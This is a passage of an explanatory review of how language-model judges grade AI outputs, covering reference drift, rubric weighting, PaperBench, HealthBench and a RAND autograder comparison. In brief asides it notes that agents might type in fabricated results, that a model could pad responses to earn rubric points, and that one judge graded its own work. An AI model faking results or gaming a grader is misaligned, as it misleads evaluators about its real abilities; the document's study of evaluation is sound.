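A reference can also be correct but leave out other acceptable answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied this with short factual questions, each with a list of accepted answers. They first used a script that required an exact match, which rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and all 26 wrong ones. A looser script, which only checked whether the text contained an accepted answer, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones.

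A model judge can recognize paraphrases of the reference answers, but the references don't help it recognize a correct answer they omit. Of 624 answers, a judge that used only the references wrongly failed 66 and wrongly passed five. Most of the false fails involved incomplete references. In one later case, the references were out of date.

Longer answers show the same pattern. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected questions about fire-safety law that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's replies. One question was whether an open-air corridor counts towards a building's floor area. GPT-4o answered the questions, and a GPT-4o judge compared its answers with the official replies. Two of the researchers then graded the answers and agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88).

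The judge agreed with the human verdicts on 88.3% of the answers (a kappa of about 0.74). It wrongly failed 10.8% and wrongly passed 0.9%. Most of the false fails occurred when the official reply was short and the model's answer was more detailed, because the judge treated the reply as the complete standard and marked the extra detail as a fault. The false passes were general answers that left out something essential, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

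### When to trust a match

In both studies, a match with the reference was much better evidence that an answer was right than a mismatch was that it was wrong. By Chae and colleagues' figures, about 1.4% of the judge's "correct" verdicts were wrong, compared with 28% of its "incorrect" verdicts. Feng and colleagues looked up the facts behind 400 answers already labelled as agreeing or disagreeing with the reference. They estimate that about 4% of the answers labelled as agreeing were false, and that about 30% of those labelled as disagreeing were true. Mismatches are less reliable because a right answer can differ from a correct reference in many ways, while a wrong answer rarely agrees with one.

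This suggests that a judge should accept an output that matches a verified reference, and should check any other output against independent facts before rejecting it. For the lease, neither the cash answer nor the asset answer matches the expert's $7,875. A judge that looks up IFRS 16 would find that the expert's treatment is optional, so the asset answer may be right. It would also find that neither treatment allows an expense of $3,000.

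Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm on this rule. A model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, so that the agent's answer can't influence the search results, and condenses what it finds into a short note. The judge then fills in a fixed form, and a program converts the form into a score between 0 and 1. An answer that matches the reference counts as correct without using the note. For other answers, the judge uses the note. If the note doesn't contain enough to decide, the score depends on how closely the answer relates to the reference or on the judge's own knowledge. The program also lowers the score if the answer contains a false statement about the thing asked, even if the answer matches the reference.

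On new questions, FactForm deducted an average of 0.08 points from correct answers, while a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts from the references alone deducted 0.20. But FactForm also gave wrong answers more credit, an average of 0.07 points instead of 0.03, and cost about four times as much. Where the references were complete, simple matching was more accurate. These results are for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the simpler judges, so the size of the benefit depends on the model.

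The rule also depends on how often the agent is right. In Chae and colleagues' data, 72% of the answers were correct. The judge rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted 3.2% of the wrong ones. If it made errors at the same rates on a harder task, where only 20% of the answers were correct, the pattern would reverse:

| Share of answers that are correct | "Correct" verdicts that are wrong | "Incorrect" verdicts that are wrong |
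|---|---|---|
| 72% (the study) | 1.4% | 28% |
| 20% (hypothetical) | 13% | 4% |

When agents fail most of a benchmark, an evaluator with limited time should therefore recheck the passes first. There are few of them, and even a low rate of false passes can account for much of the agent's score.

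## When do judges stop following the reference?

A match with a verified reference is good evidence only if the judge grades by the reference in its prompt. Judges sometimes depart from the reference or grading scale in their instructions, a problem called reference drift. A judge may overrule the reference because it conflicts with what the model learned in training, or it may find a mistake but deduct fewer points than the scale requires. Its standard may also change over time because earlier scores have entered its prompt or because someone has replaced the model or reworded the instructions.

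### When the judge disagrees with the reference

Suppose Abigail's company treats its leased telephones as an asset, so the expert's reference gives a total charge of $8,030. An agent reports the same figure. A judge that applies the simpler accounting treatment might calculate $7,875 and reject the agent's answer, even though it matches the reference.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured how often judges do this by giving them false references on purpose. They took short factual questions from four collections and replaced each reference with a wrong answer that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge. A language model then wrote one answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the false one. This gives four pairings per question. One question asked how many University of California schools there are:

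| Reference | Answer to grade | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (original) | 10 | Correct |
| 10 (original) | 126 | Incorrect |
| 126 (swapped) | 126 | Correct |
| 126 (swapped) | 10 | Incorrect |

The right verdict depends only on whether the answer matches the reference. Lee and colleagues calculated the judge's accuracy separately for the original and the swapped references, then took the difference:

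accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that always followed the reference would have a gap of zero. One that graded only from its own knowledge would get the first two rows right and the last two wrong, for a gap of 100 percentage points. A judge that rejected every answer whenever the reference was false would score 50% on the swapped references.

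The gap was largest on SciQ, a collection of science questions, when the false reference was a random answer of the same type from another question. The table shows six of the 13 judges. The last two columns split the swapped accuracy into its two pairings. (For the larger reasoning version of Qwen-3, the published parts and total differ slightly.)

| Judge | Original references | Swapped references | Accepted the answer matching the false reference | Rejected the true answer |
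|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

The judges failed in different ways. GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B rejected almost every answer when the reference was false, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge. The small reasoning model passed most answers that agreed with either one. Llama came closest to ignoring the reference, since it passed the true answer more often than the one that matched the reference.

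Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of model judges, but their results support a narrower claim, because the loss of accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four collections. On the science questions, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version of the same size lost 49.3, which suggests that reasoning training explains much of the difference. Among models without such training, larger ones were not consistently better than smaller ones. Reasoning training wasn't sufficient either, as the 4B model with it still lost 40 points.

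GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so the best current judges can probably follow a short reference at least as well as it did. It is less clear whether they can also follow a long one, because each reference in this experiment was a single fact, which makes a match easy to see. A judge that compares two consultancy reports has to decide what counts as a match, and its own opinions can more easily influence that decision.

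The random swaps also exaggerate the problem. If the reference gives "126" as the number of University of California schools, a judge might reasonably treat it as a data error. When Lee and colleagues used plausible wrong answers instead, GPT-4o's gap on the science questions shrank from 48.7 to 22.0 points.

### Is the judge's own knowledge the cause?

To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues took questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The accuracy gap almost disappeared once the false reference agreed with the judge. They conclude that judges can do the comparison well and fail only when the reference contradicts their own answer.

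The result doesn't completely fit that explanation. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge's own answer, so a judge that always preferred its own answer should have been less accurate with the original references. But the two accuracies were nearly equal. This is probably because models are less confident in their answers to questions they get wrong, and accept a different answer when shown one.

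Two other results suggest that the strength of the belief matters. Gaps were larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. The second result is somewhat reassuring, because references about recent events are the most likely to contradict an older model for a good reason.

Krumdick and colleagues' study also offers direct evidence that judges often accept correction from a correct reference, since the expert's answer helped GPT-4o most on the questions it had missed. The swapped-reference experiment mostly measures whether a judge will accept something it confidently and correctly considers false. A judge that overrules a correct expert is usually a bigger problem for evaluators, and on short questions this seems to be less common.

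### Instructions that didn't fix it

One possible remedy is to tell the judge more firmly to use the reference. Lee and colleagues tested this and three other prompts on GPT-4o. The table gives the accuracy gap on the science questions, in percentage points.

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| "Use only the reference, not outside knowledge" | 34.1 | 20.2 |
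| Examples of grading with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The firm instruction removed less than a third of the gap under random swaps. The SAGE prompt described earlier contains a similar instruction, so an evaluator should test it on the judge in use before relying on it.

Step-by-step reasoning helped when the false reference was plausible and did harm when it was absurd. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which GPT-4o followed a random false reference under the standard prompt but abandoned it when asked to reason. In all 50, the judge used outside knowledge in its written reasoning. When one reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the judge wrote that the answer repeated "the incorrect entity", stated that the right answer was Shere Khan and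 failed it. Asking an ordinary model to reason in writing is evidently not the same as using a model trained to reason, though Lee and colleagues didn't try these prompts on the reasoning models.

### Finding the error but not deducting the points

A judge can accept the reference and still misapply its scoring scale. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 answers that high-school students wrote to 14 exam problems. Each judge received the problem, the student's answer and a reference solution that listed the points for each step.

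The scale was clear enough for people to apply. When a second expert regraded 50 answers, the two experts gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more. The four model judges matched the expert's score on only 26% to 38% of the answers. They were off by at least two points on 26% of the answers (Qwen 3.5 Plus) to 49% (DeepSeek-V3.2).

In one problem, students had to simplify a trigonometric function and then prove several things about it. One student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x*, when it equals sin 2*x*, so the rest of the work dealt with the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Google's Gemini 3 Pro labelled the same step a "Major Error" but gave 11, with the explanation that the later steps were valid given the earlier mistake. The marking scale didn't allow such credit here, though many teachers do give it.

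In another problem, a student had to show that a sequence was geometric, meaning that each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The student checked only the first three terms and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both faults. It deducted one of seven points for the missing proof and three of seven for the second part, giving 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

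Mao and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, and both come from one judge, so they don't show how often a judge identifies an error but deducts too few points for it. The wider pattern is consistent with them. Among 64 answers on which Gemini's score differed from the expert's by at least two points, the largest group (26) involved disagreement over how severely to penalise a mistake. In another 20, the expert penalised gaps in the logic more heavily than Gemini did.

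Extra instructions didn't help much here either. Gemini's grades were off by two points or more on 28.7% of answers with the standard prompt, 34.8% with an added verification step and 31.2% when several copies voted. Even when shown two graded answers to the same problem, the best two judges stayed below 40% exact agreement.

Mao and colleagues also had language models write 224 solutions to the same problems, which experts graded too. These solutions may be more relevant to evaluating agents. On them, Gemini's share of errors of two points or more fell to 12.8%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 41.1% to 26.9%. Judges therefore seem to apply a scale better to machine-written work, though still much less consistently than the two experts did.

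Judges can also depart from a scale by grading too harshly. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven gave lower average scores than the human graders, by up to 189 points. The human scores are a weak standard because they came from online correction platforms, with little information about the graders. But the models were also harsher on English essays that had two trained graders each. Their average scores were lower than the humans' by 12% to 31% of the scale, while the two humans differed by about 1%.

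If a judge can find errors but can't deduct the right number of points for them, it makes sense to have code make the deductions. The judge could answer whether the function was simplified correctly, and if it wasn't, code could withhold the points for everything that depends on it. Sun and colleagues' gates work this way. The evaluator has to decide in advance which later steps an error should invalidate. Mao and colleagues didn't test this method.

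### When the standard changes over time

A shift in a judge's scores is evidence that its standard has moved only if the shift is larger than the normal variation between repeated gradings. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models grade data science projects against a 26-item rubric. When the same model graded the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. In the third round of a revision loop, 51% of the changes in score were no larger than this noise. Quick verdicts can be more stable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports average test-retest reliability, where 1 is perfect, of 0.943 for 16 judges on MT-Bench and 0.911 on a harder benchmark.

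#### A new model or a new prompt

Replacing the judge with its successor often causes such a shift. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays. All five changes were larger than chance would explain:

| Change of judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
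| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 for grading essays between two terms, its students' average would drop by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. An evaluator who checked only the correlation with human scores would probably miss this, because all 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together, so it doesn't change if one of them takes 133 points off every essay.

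Newer judges aren't consistently harsher or more lenient, and the average can hide other changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used successive versions of three open-weight models to score machine-learning research proposals, and found a different kind of change in each:

- **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6** mostly moved the whole scale. The newer version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation.
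- **Gemma 3 to 4** changed the order. The newer version was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so the average hardly moved.
- **Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2** nearly stopped distinguishing between proposals and gave 93% of them the same score.

Adding a constant can correct most of a uniform shift in scores, but no formula based on the old scores can restore a changed order. If a lab funded the top 30% of proposals, switching versions would replace 37% to 59% of those funded. Some of that turnover is noise, but it was 12 to 35 percentage points higher than when the same version scored the proposals twice.

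The new Mistral judge still wrote specific comments about each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than the sound ones. As with the exam answers, the judge failed at turning faults into a score. A paraphrased prompt restored part of the spread in its scores, and they didn't collapse when the same judge reviewed code.

Rewording the rubric can also change which judges are harsher than others. Sunkavalli ranked the judges from harshest to most lenient, paraphrased the rubric and ranked them again. Roughly 94% of the pairs of judges kept their order in Portuguese, but only about 78% did in English.

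These essays and proposals had no reference answers, so the results show drift from a scale rather than from a reference. A reference might make successive judges' scores more consistent, but only if the judges follow it equally well. Lee and colleagues' figures suggest they may not. On the swapped science questions, GPT-4o scored 49.8%, GPT-4.1 56.7% and GPT-5 95.3%. If a benchmark contains wrong references, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge could change the agents' scores even though the references and answers stay the same.

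#### Earlier scores and long sessions

In a revision loop, the judge's prompt may still contain the previous draft's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether this affects the judge's scores, using 20 fixed texts, a scale from 0 to 5 and a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also included a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a random earlier score that was always below the pass mark.

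Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and the share of texts they passed fell by 22 and 14 percentage points. The earlier score may not explain the whole drop, because the note also contained the attempt number. Even so, a draft that has improved enough to pass could fail because an earlier draft failed.

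Seeing an old verdict can also make a judge less likely to correct a mistake. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to classify 222 messages that another model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when it could. A warning to disregard earlier results prevented a loss of accuracy on a second set of messages, but didn't reduce the shift in numerical scores on the one text where they tried it. The simplest solution is to leave old scores out of the prompt. Zhang and Yang did so in a six-round revision loop, where the judge started afresh each round, and detected no moderate or large inflation in its scores.

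There is little evidence on long review sessions. The judge graded one item at a time in all of these experiments, so they don't show whether a judge that grades 50 different reports in one conversation becomes harsher, becomes more lenient or starts comparing each report with the last one instead of with its reference.

### Should a judge obey a wrong reference?

Lee and colleagues count it as a success when a judge follows a false reference, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent's answer is true would count it as a failure. With false references on the science questions, GPT-5, the judge that followed references most closely, passed 98.8% of the false answers that matched them and only 8.2% of the true answers.

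A judge that departs from a wrong reference doesn't necessarily grade more accurately. GPT-4o passed only 14.0% of the false answers that matched the wrong reference, but it also passed only 14.5% of the true answers. A judge that is free to overrule references may also do so when the expert is right, for instance when a rule has changed since the model's training or a company has its own accounting policy.

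One reply is that the judge should grade strictly by the reference and report, in a separate field, any reason to think the reference is wrong. A person then checks the reported references, corrects the faulty ones and has every affected output graded again. Until then, all agents are graded by the same standard.

Having the judge flag references that look wrong could save a lot of expert time. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 500 references are wrong, and the judge flags 16 of these and 24 of the 480 good ones. An expert who reads the 40 flagged references instead of all 500 can correct 16 of the 20 errors. The other four are probably errors the judge would make too.

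The arrangement also assumes that a judge can doubt a reference and still apply it, which none of these experiments tested directly. GPT-5's results make this plausible for strong reasoning models. But GPT-4o followed absurd references less often when it had to write out its reasoning, so asking a similar judge for its objections might make the grading worse.

Separate calls to the model may reduce this risk. One call would compare the agent's output with the reference, and another would check the reference against independent sources without seeing the output. Sunkavalli found a similar benefit in essay scoring. When a judge scored all five criteria in one call, its general impression of the essay influenced every score, and using a separate call for each criterion roughly halved this effect.

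A judge's separate report that the reference looks wrong is less useful when the verdict takes effect immediately. If a company's software posts every approved figure to the accounts, it has to hold any entry with such a report until somebody has read the report.

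## How is an output graded when there is no reference?

Often nobody has done the work before, or paying an expert to do it just for grading would cost too much. A judge can then score the output on a scale, pick the better of two outputs, or check the output against a rubric.

### Scales and pairs

A rating scale needs the least preparation. In *PaperClaw* (2026), which tested an AI system that writes research papers, a Claude model rated each paper from 1 to 10 for novelty, soundness, experimental rigour and clarity, and gave a separate overall score. Short descriptions called anchors defined the numbers. A 7 or 8, for example, meant a good paper with minor weaknesses that a revision would fix.

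Anchors leave many decisions to the judge. When grading the cash answer to the lease question, it would have to decide whether the wrong expense is a minor weakness.

Choosing between two outputs is easier in one respect, because the judge doesn't have to apply a scale consistently to every output, but it produces only a ranking. If the judge compares the cash answer with one that charges the whole $21,000 to 2023, it will prefer one of them even though both are wrong. GDPval avoided this problem by comparing each output with an expert's, which requires a reference. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since ten agents form 45 pairs on every task, and the order in which the judge sees the two outputs can affect its choice. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, adds that pairwise grading is of little use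 when there is only one output or when the evaluator needs to know how much better one output is than another.

### Adding up a rubric

With a rubric, the judge decides whether the output meets each criterion, and code adds up the points. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the usual formula:

score = points for all criteria the output meets / total of the positive points

Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points, so an output loses marks for meeting them. The denominator includes only the positive points, so an output with every merit and no faults scores 100%.

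Here is a five-line rubric for the lease, applied to the three answers from earlier:

| Criterion | Points | Cash answer | Incomplete answer | Asset answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the exemption for cheap items | +2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Totals the payments at $21,000 | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives an expense of $7,875 for 2023 | +4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gives an accrual of $4,875 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treats the cash paid as the year's expense | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
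| **Score** | | **1/10 = 10%** | **8/10 = 80%** | **2/10 = 20%** |

The weights matter. If the four positive criteria counted equally and the negative one didn't exist, the cash answer would score 50%, twice as much as the valid asset answer. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a response that names the wrong capital of France outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem because they reward or punish the same thing more than once. In the lease rubric, an agent that confuses cash with cost misses the four points for the expense and loses three more for the confusion. Rubric writers should include such overlap only on purpose.

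*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria with weights set by finance experts. Each category has a fixed share of the total, so adding checks to a category doesn't increase its weight. When all the criteria apply, the accuracy of the final calculation accounts for 10.36% of the score and the right file extension for 0.08%. A spreadsheet whose only fault was a wrong final figure could still score nearly 90%. An evaluator who considers such a spreadsheet useless would need a gate that sets the whole score to zero, like those in *Agents' Last Exam*.

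### When a rubric is a reference in another form

An expert who writes a rubric decides in advance what matters and how much, and a judge with less knowledge can then apply those decisions to any number of outputs. The lease rubric also works as a reference divided into parts, because two of its lines contain the expert's figures. A judge using it needs to know almost nothing about IFRS 16, but it will mark down the asset answer, just as it would if it had the expert's answer.

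For *Xpertbench* (2026), a language model drafted rubric criteria from the task and an expert's reference answer, and experts then revised the draft and set the weights. An error in the reference can end up in the rubric unless an expert notices it.

The expert could instead write criteria that allow for other approaches. The first line of the lease rubric might accept any treatment that IFRS 16 permits, and the third might accept either $7,875 or, if the telephones are treated as an asset, about $8,030. The asset answer's score would then rise from 20% to 80%. An even broader criterion, such as "the expense is correct", would cover approaches the expert hadn't thought of, but the judge would have to work out the right figure itself.

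The asset answer would still lose two points for not reporting an accrual, even though that treatment doesn't produce one. In *RAR^2* (2026), experts found that about 13% to 15% of the criteria they checked didn't apply to the response. If the judge can mark a criterion as inapplicable and code removes its points from the total, the asset answer scores 8 out of 8.

A rubric can also omit something important. An agent could get every figure right, then advise Abigail to backdate an invoice, and lose no points on any of the five lines. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, measures such gaps by having experts criticise the outputs freely, then calculating the share of their criticisms that the rubric addresses. An evaluator can do the same on a small scale by asking an expert to review a few high-scoring outputs without looking at the rubric.

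Even with detailed criteria, judges often disagree. *Autorubric* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 criteria to the work of three research systems. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, for a kappa of 0.53. Kappa was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest. On the strongest system's most important criteria, it was 0.31. As in GDPval, agreement was highest on the weakest work, so judges may agree less as agents improve.

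### PaperBench: a tree of requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in April 2025, uses rubrics to grade work that takes human experts days. It asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a leading conference. The agent received the paper and some clarifications but could not see the rubric or use the original code. It had to write a program that reproduced the results. The researchers then ran the program on a fresh machine to separate real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

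Each rubric is a tree whose top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The researchers divided this into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves, with between 69 and 1,963 per paper.

The judge passes or fails each leaf. Each requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. A leaf's share of the final score is therefore its own relative weight multiplied by the relative weights of the requirements above it. If a leaf has 25% of the weight within its branch, and the branch has 60% of the weight at the top level, the leaf is worth 0.25 × 0.60 = 15% of the final score.

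Two engineers drafted each rubric and one of the paper's authors corrected it, which took tens of hours per paper. The author could say which results mattered most and settle points the paper left unclear. The rubrics also partly serve as references, since many leaves require a result that the paper reports, and the judge is given the paper too.

Each leaf covers one of three questions: whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. The first two give agents credit for partial progress, so the total is easy to misread. The best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. It earned 35.4% of the marks for writing code, but only 1.8% for running it and 0.7% for matching results, so it reproduced almost none of the findings.

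#### Testing the judge

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built a model judge that considers one leaf at a time. When an attempt is too long for one prompt, the judge first picks the ten files most relevant to that leaf. To test it, the researchers graded five replication attempts by hand and compared the verdicts. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's passes that were right) and recall (the share of the satisfied requirements that it passed):

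F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Judge | F1 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini, which gave the wrong verdict on about one leaf in six. It did best at checking results (0.94) and worst at deciding whether code was correct (0.72), the type of leaf on which agents earned most of their marks. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but a general tendency to be lenient wouldn't. The test is also small, and it uses the human grades as the correct answers, so it doesn't measure how often two experts would disagree.

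#### A successor outside machine learning

In October 2026, the company UniPat AI published *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that extends this approach to fields such as antenna design, photonics and chemistry. It has 93 tasks with 3,168 weighted criteria. The benchmark reruns the agent's work from scratch, then uses fixed checks for whatever a program can verify, such as units and numerical tolerances. GPT-5.6-sol judges the criteria that need scientific interpretation. Unlike PaperBench's judge, this judge can also consult logs and data from an expert's successful reproduction, so the method combines a rubric with a reference.

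The best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, earned 59.1% of the available marks on average, but scored above 90% on only 13 of the 93 tasks. As with PaperBench, the average makes the agents look closer to reproducing the papers than they are. Wu and colleagues tested each rubric on successful, partial and invalid attempts, and two other experts reviewed each task. However, Wu and colleagues don't report how often the judge agrees with human graders, so the accuracy of PaperBench's older judge is better documented. The judge, GPT-5.6-sol, was also one of the ten agents compared, so it graded its own work.

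### HealthBench: physicians' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has short rubrics for thousands of cases instead of deep trees for a few. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional, with 48,562 unique criteria, about ten per conversation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that 262 physicians were involved.

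The criteria include factual accuracy and whether the model tells someone to seek urgent care when necessary. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has positive or negative points. For a message about sudden chest pain, a physician might assign eight points for urging the person to call an ambulance and minus eight for suggesting that they wait until morning.

GPT-4.1 applies the criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a similar Chinese benchmark, notes that OpenAI validated this grader afterwards against physicians' agreement. This check can show whether the grader applies the criteria as physicians would, but not whether the criteria and their weights are right. *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench gives no clear reason why one point counts for more than another and doesn't link its criteria to medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates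 criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. This makes their origin easier to trace, though a guideline may not cover an unusual patient, for whom a physician's judgement is most useful.

#### HealthBench's successors

OpenAI followed HealthBench in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as a set of 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric, with scores adjusted for response length. Without an adjustment, a model could gain points by writing longer responses that cover more of the criteria. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes using both benchmarks to evaluate its 2026 models.

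OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the questions in their own specialties, with unlimited time and web access. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored higher than the physicians. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has better clinical judgement, because a physician who gives a colleague a brief and correct answer may leave out several points that the rubric rewards.

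Other successors changed the scoring or the task. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases and gives no credit to a response that covers too few criteria. It also uses two model judges, one trained under physicians' supervision. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also describes, is closer to agents' work because the agent carries out tasks in electronic health records. Its 100 cases have 670 checkpoints in total. A program checks the state of the records, and a rubric covers the agent's reasoning and documentation.

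### One prompt or many?

An evaluator who has a rubric can give all of it to the judge in one prompt, or split it and ask about each part separately. Dev and colleagues compared these approaches in April 2026 and recommend the single prompt as the default. They used four sets of outputs that experts had already scored:

- 235 school essays, scored from 1 to 6
- 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 by how far the chatbot complied
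- 48 answers to specialised biology questions, with a point for each item on a list of up to 22
- 70 transcripts of agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, scored from 0 to 6

In the single-rubric method, the judge reads the experts' whole rubric and gives a score in one call. Dev and colleagues split the rubrics in two ways. For biology and DNA, the judge answered yes or no to one item per call. For essays and harmful requests, OpenAI's o4-mini broke the general rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm chose their weights. The researchers also had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, and used a program called DSPy to search for a better prompt.

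They measured each method by its normalised mean absolute error:

error = average of |judge's score − expert's score| / range of the scale

A judge that is always one point off on a scale from 0 to 6 has an error of 1/6, or 0.17. The table shows the errors for the largest of the five judges and one of the smallest (lower is better).

| Task | Judge | Single rubric | Split | Rewritten | Optimised |
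|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Essays | GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.300 |
| Harmful requests | GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Harmful requests | GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.437 | 0.149 |
| Biology | GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| Biology | GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| DNA orders | GPT-4.1 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |
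| DNA orders | GPT-4o mini | 0.105 | 0.131 | 0.214 | 0.198 |

The single rubric has the lowest error in six of the eight rows, but its advantage is smaller than RAND's summary suggests. The reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points given in the summary is relative to weaker models that used the same kind of prompt, so it mostly reflects the choice of model. Many of the differences between methods on essays and biology are within the margin of error.

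Some of the worst results may also come from faulty prompts rather than from the methods themselves. On the DNA transcripts, four of the five judges with optimised prompts had the same error, 0.188, which suggests that they gave nearly every transcript the same score. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimisation overfitted the prompts to artificial examples. The split essay rubric has a similar problem. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, its error was 0.090 on artificial essays and 0.142 on real ones.

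#### Comparison with non-experts

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1, using the single rubric, with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded all 48 biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could be chance. Grading 47 essays cost about $300 with a person and $0.19 with the model.

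This is only a pilot, with three people per task. It suggests that a model can replace untrained graders when experts have already written the rubric, but it doesn't support replacing the experts.

#### When splitting makes sense

PaperBench split its rubrics into thousands of parts, and the RAND results don't clearly count against that. RAND's essays and chatbot replies are short enough to read all at once, but a replication attempt can contain more code than fits in one prompt, and different requirements depend on different files.

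The two projects also had different targets. The experts in the RAND study gave each essay one overall grade, which need not equal the sum of grades for its parts. The same is true of grades for replies to harmful requests. The rubric there gives no credit for harmful text that isn't what the user asked for, but a judge that adds up partial criteria could easily give such a reply points. In PaperBench, the total is by definition the weighted sum of the leaves, and the researchers tested the judge on the leaves.

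Who wrote the criteria may matter even more. The split did worst on harmful requests, where a model had written the smaller criteria. On biology, where experts had written the items, grading them one at a time helped the three smaller judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error, for example, fell from 0.263 to 0.155. The two larger judges did slightly better with the whole list in one prompt. Both methods used the same expert-written list, so "simpler" here means fewer calls to the model, not a vaguer rubric.

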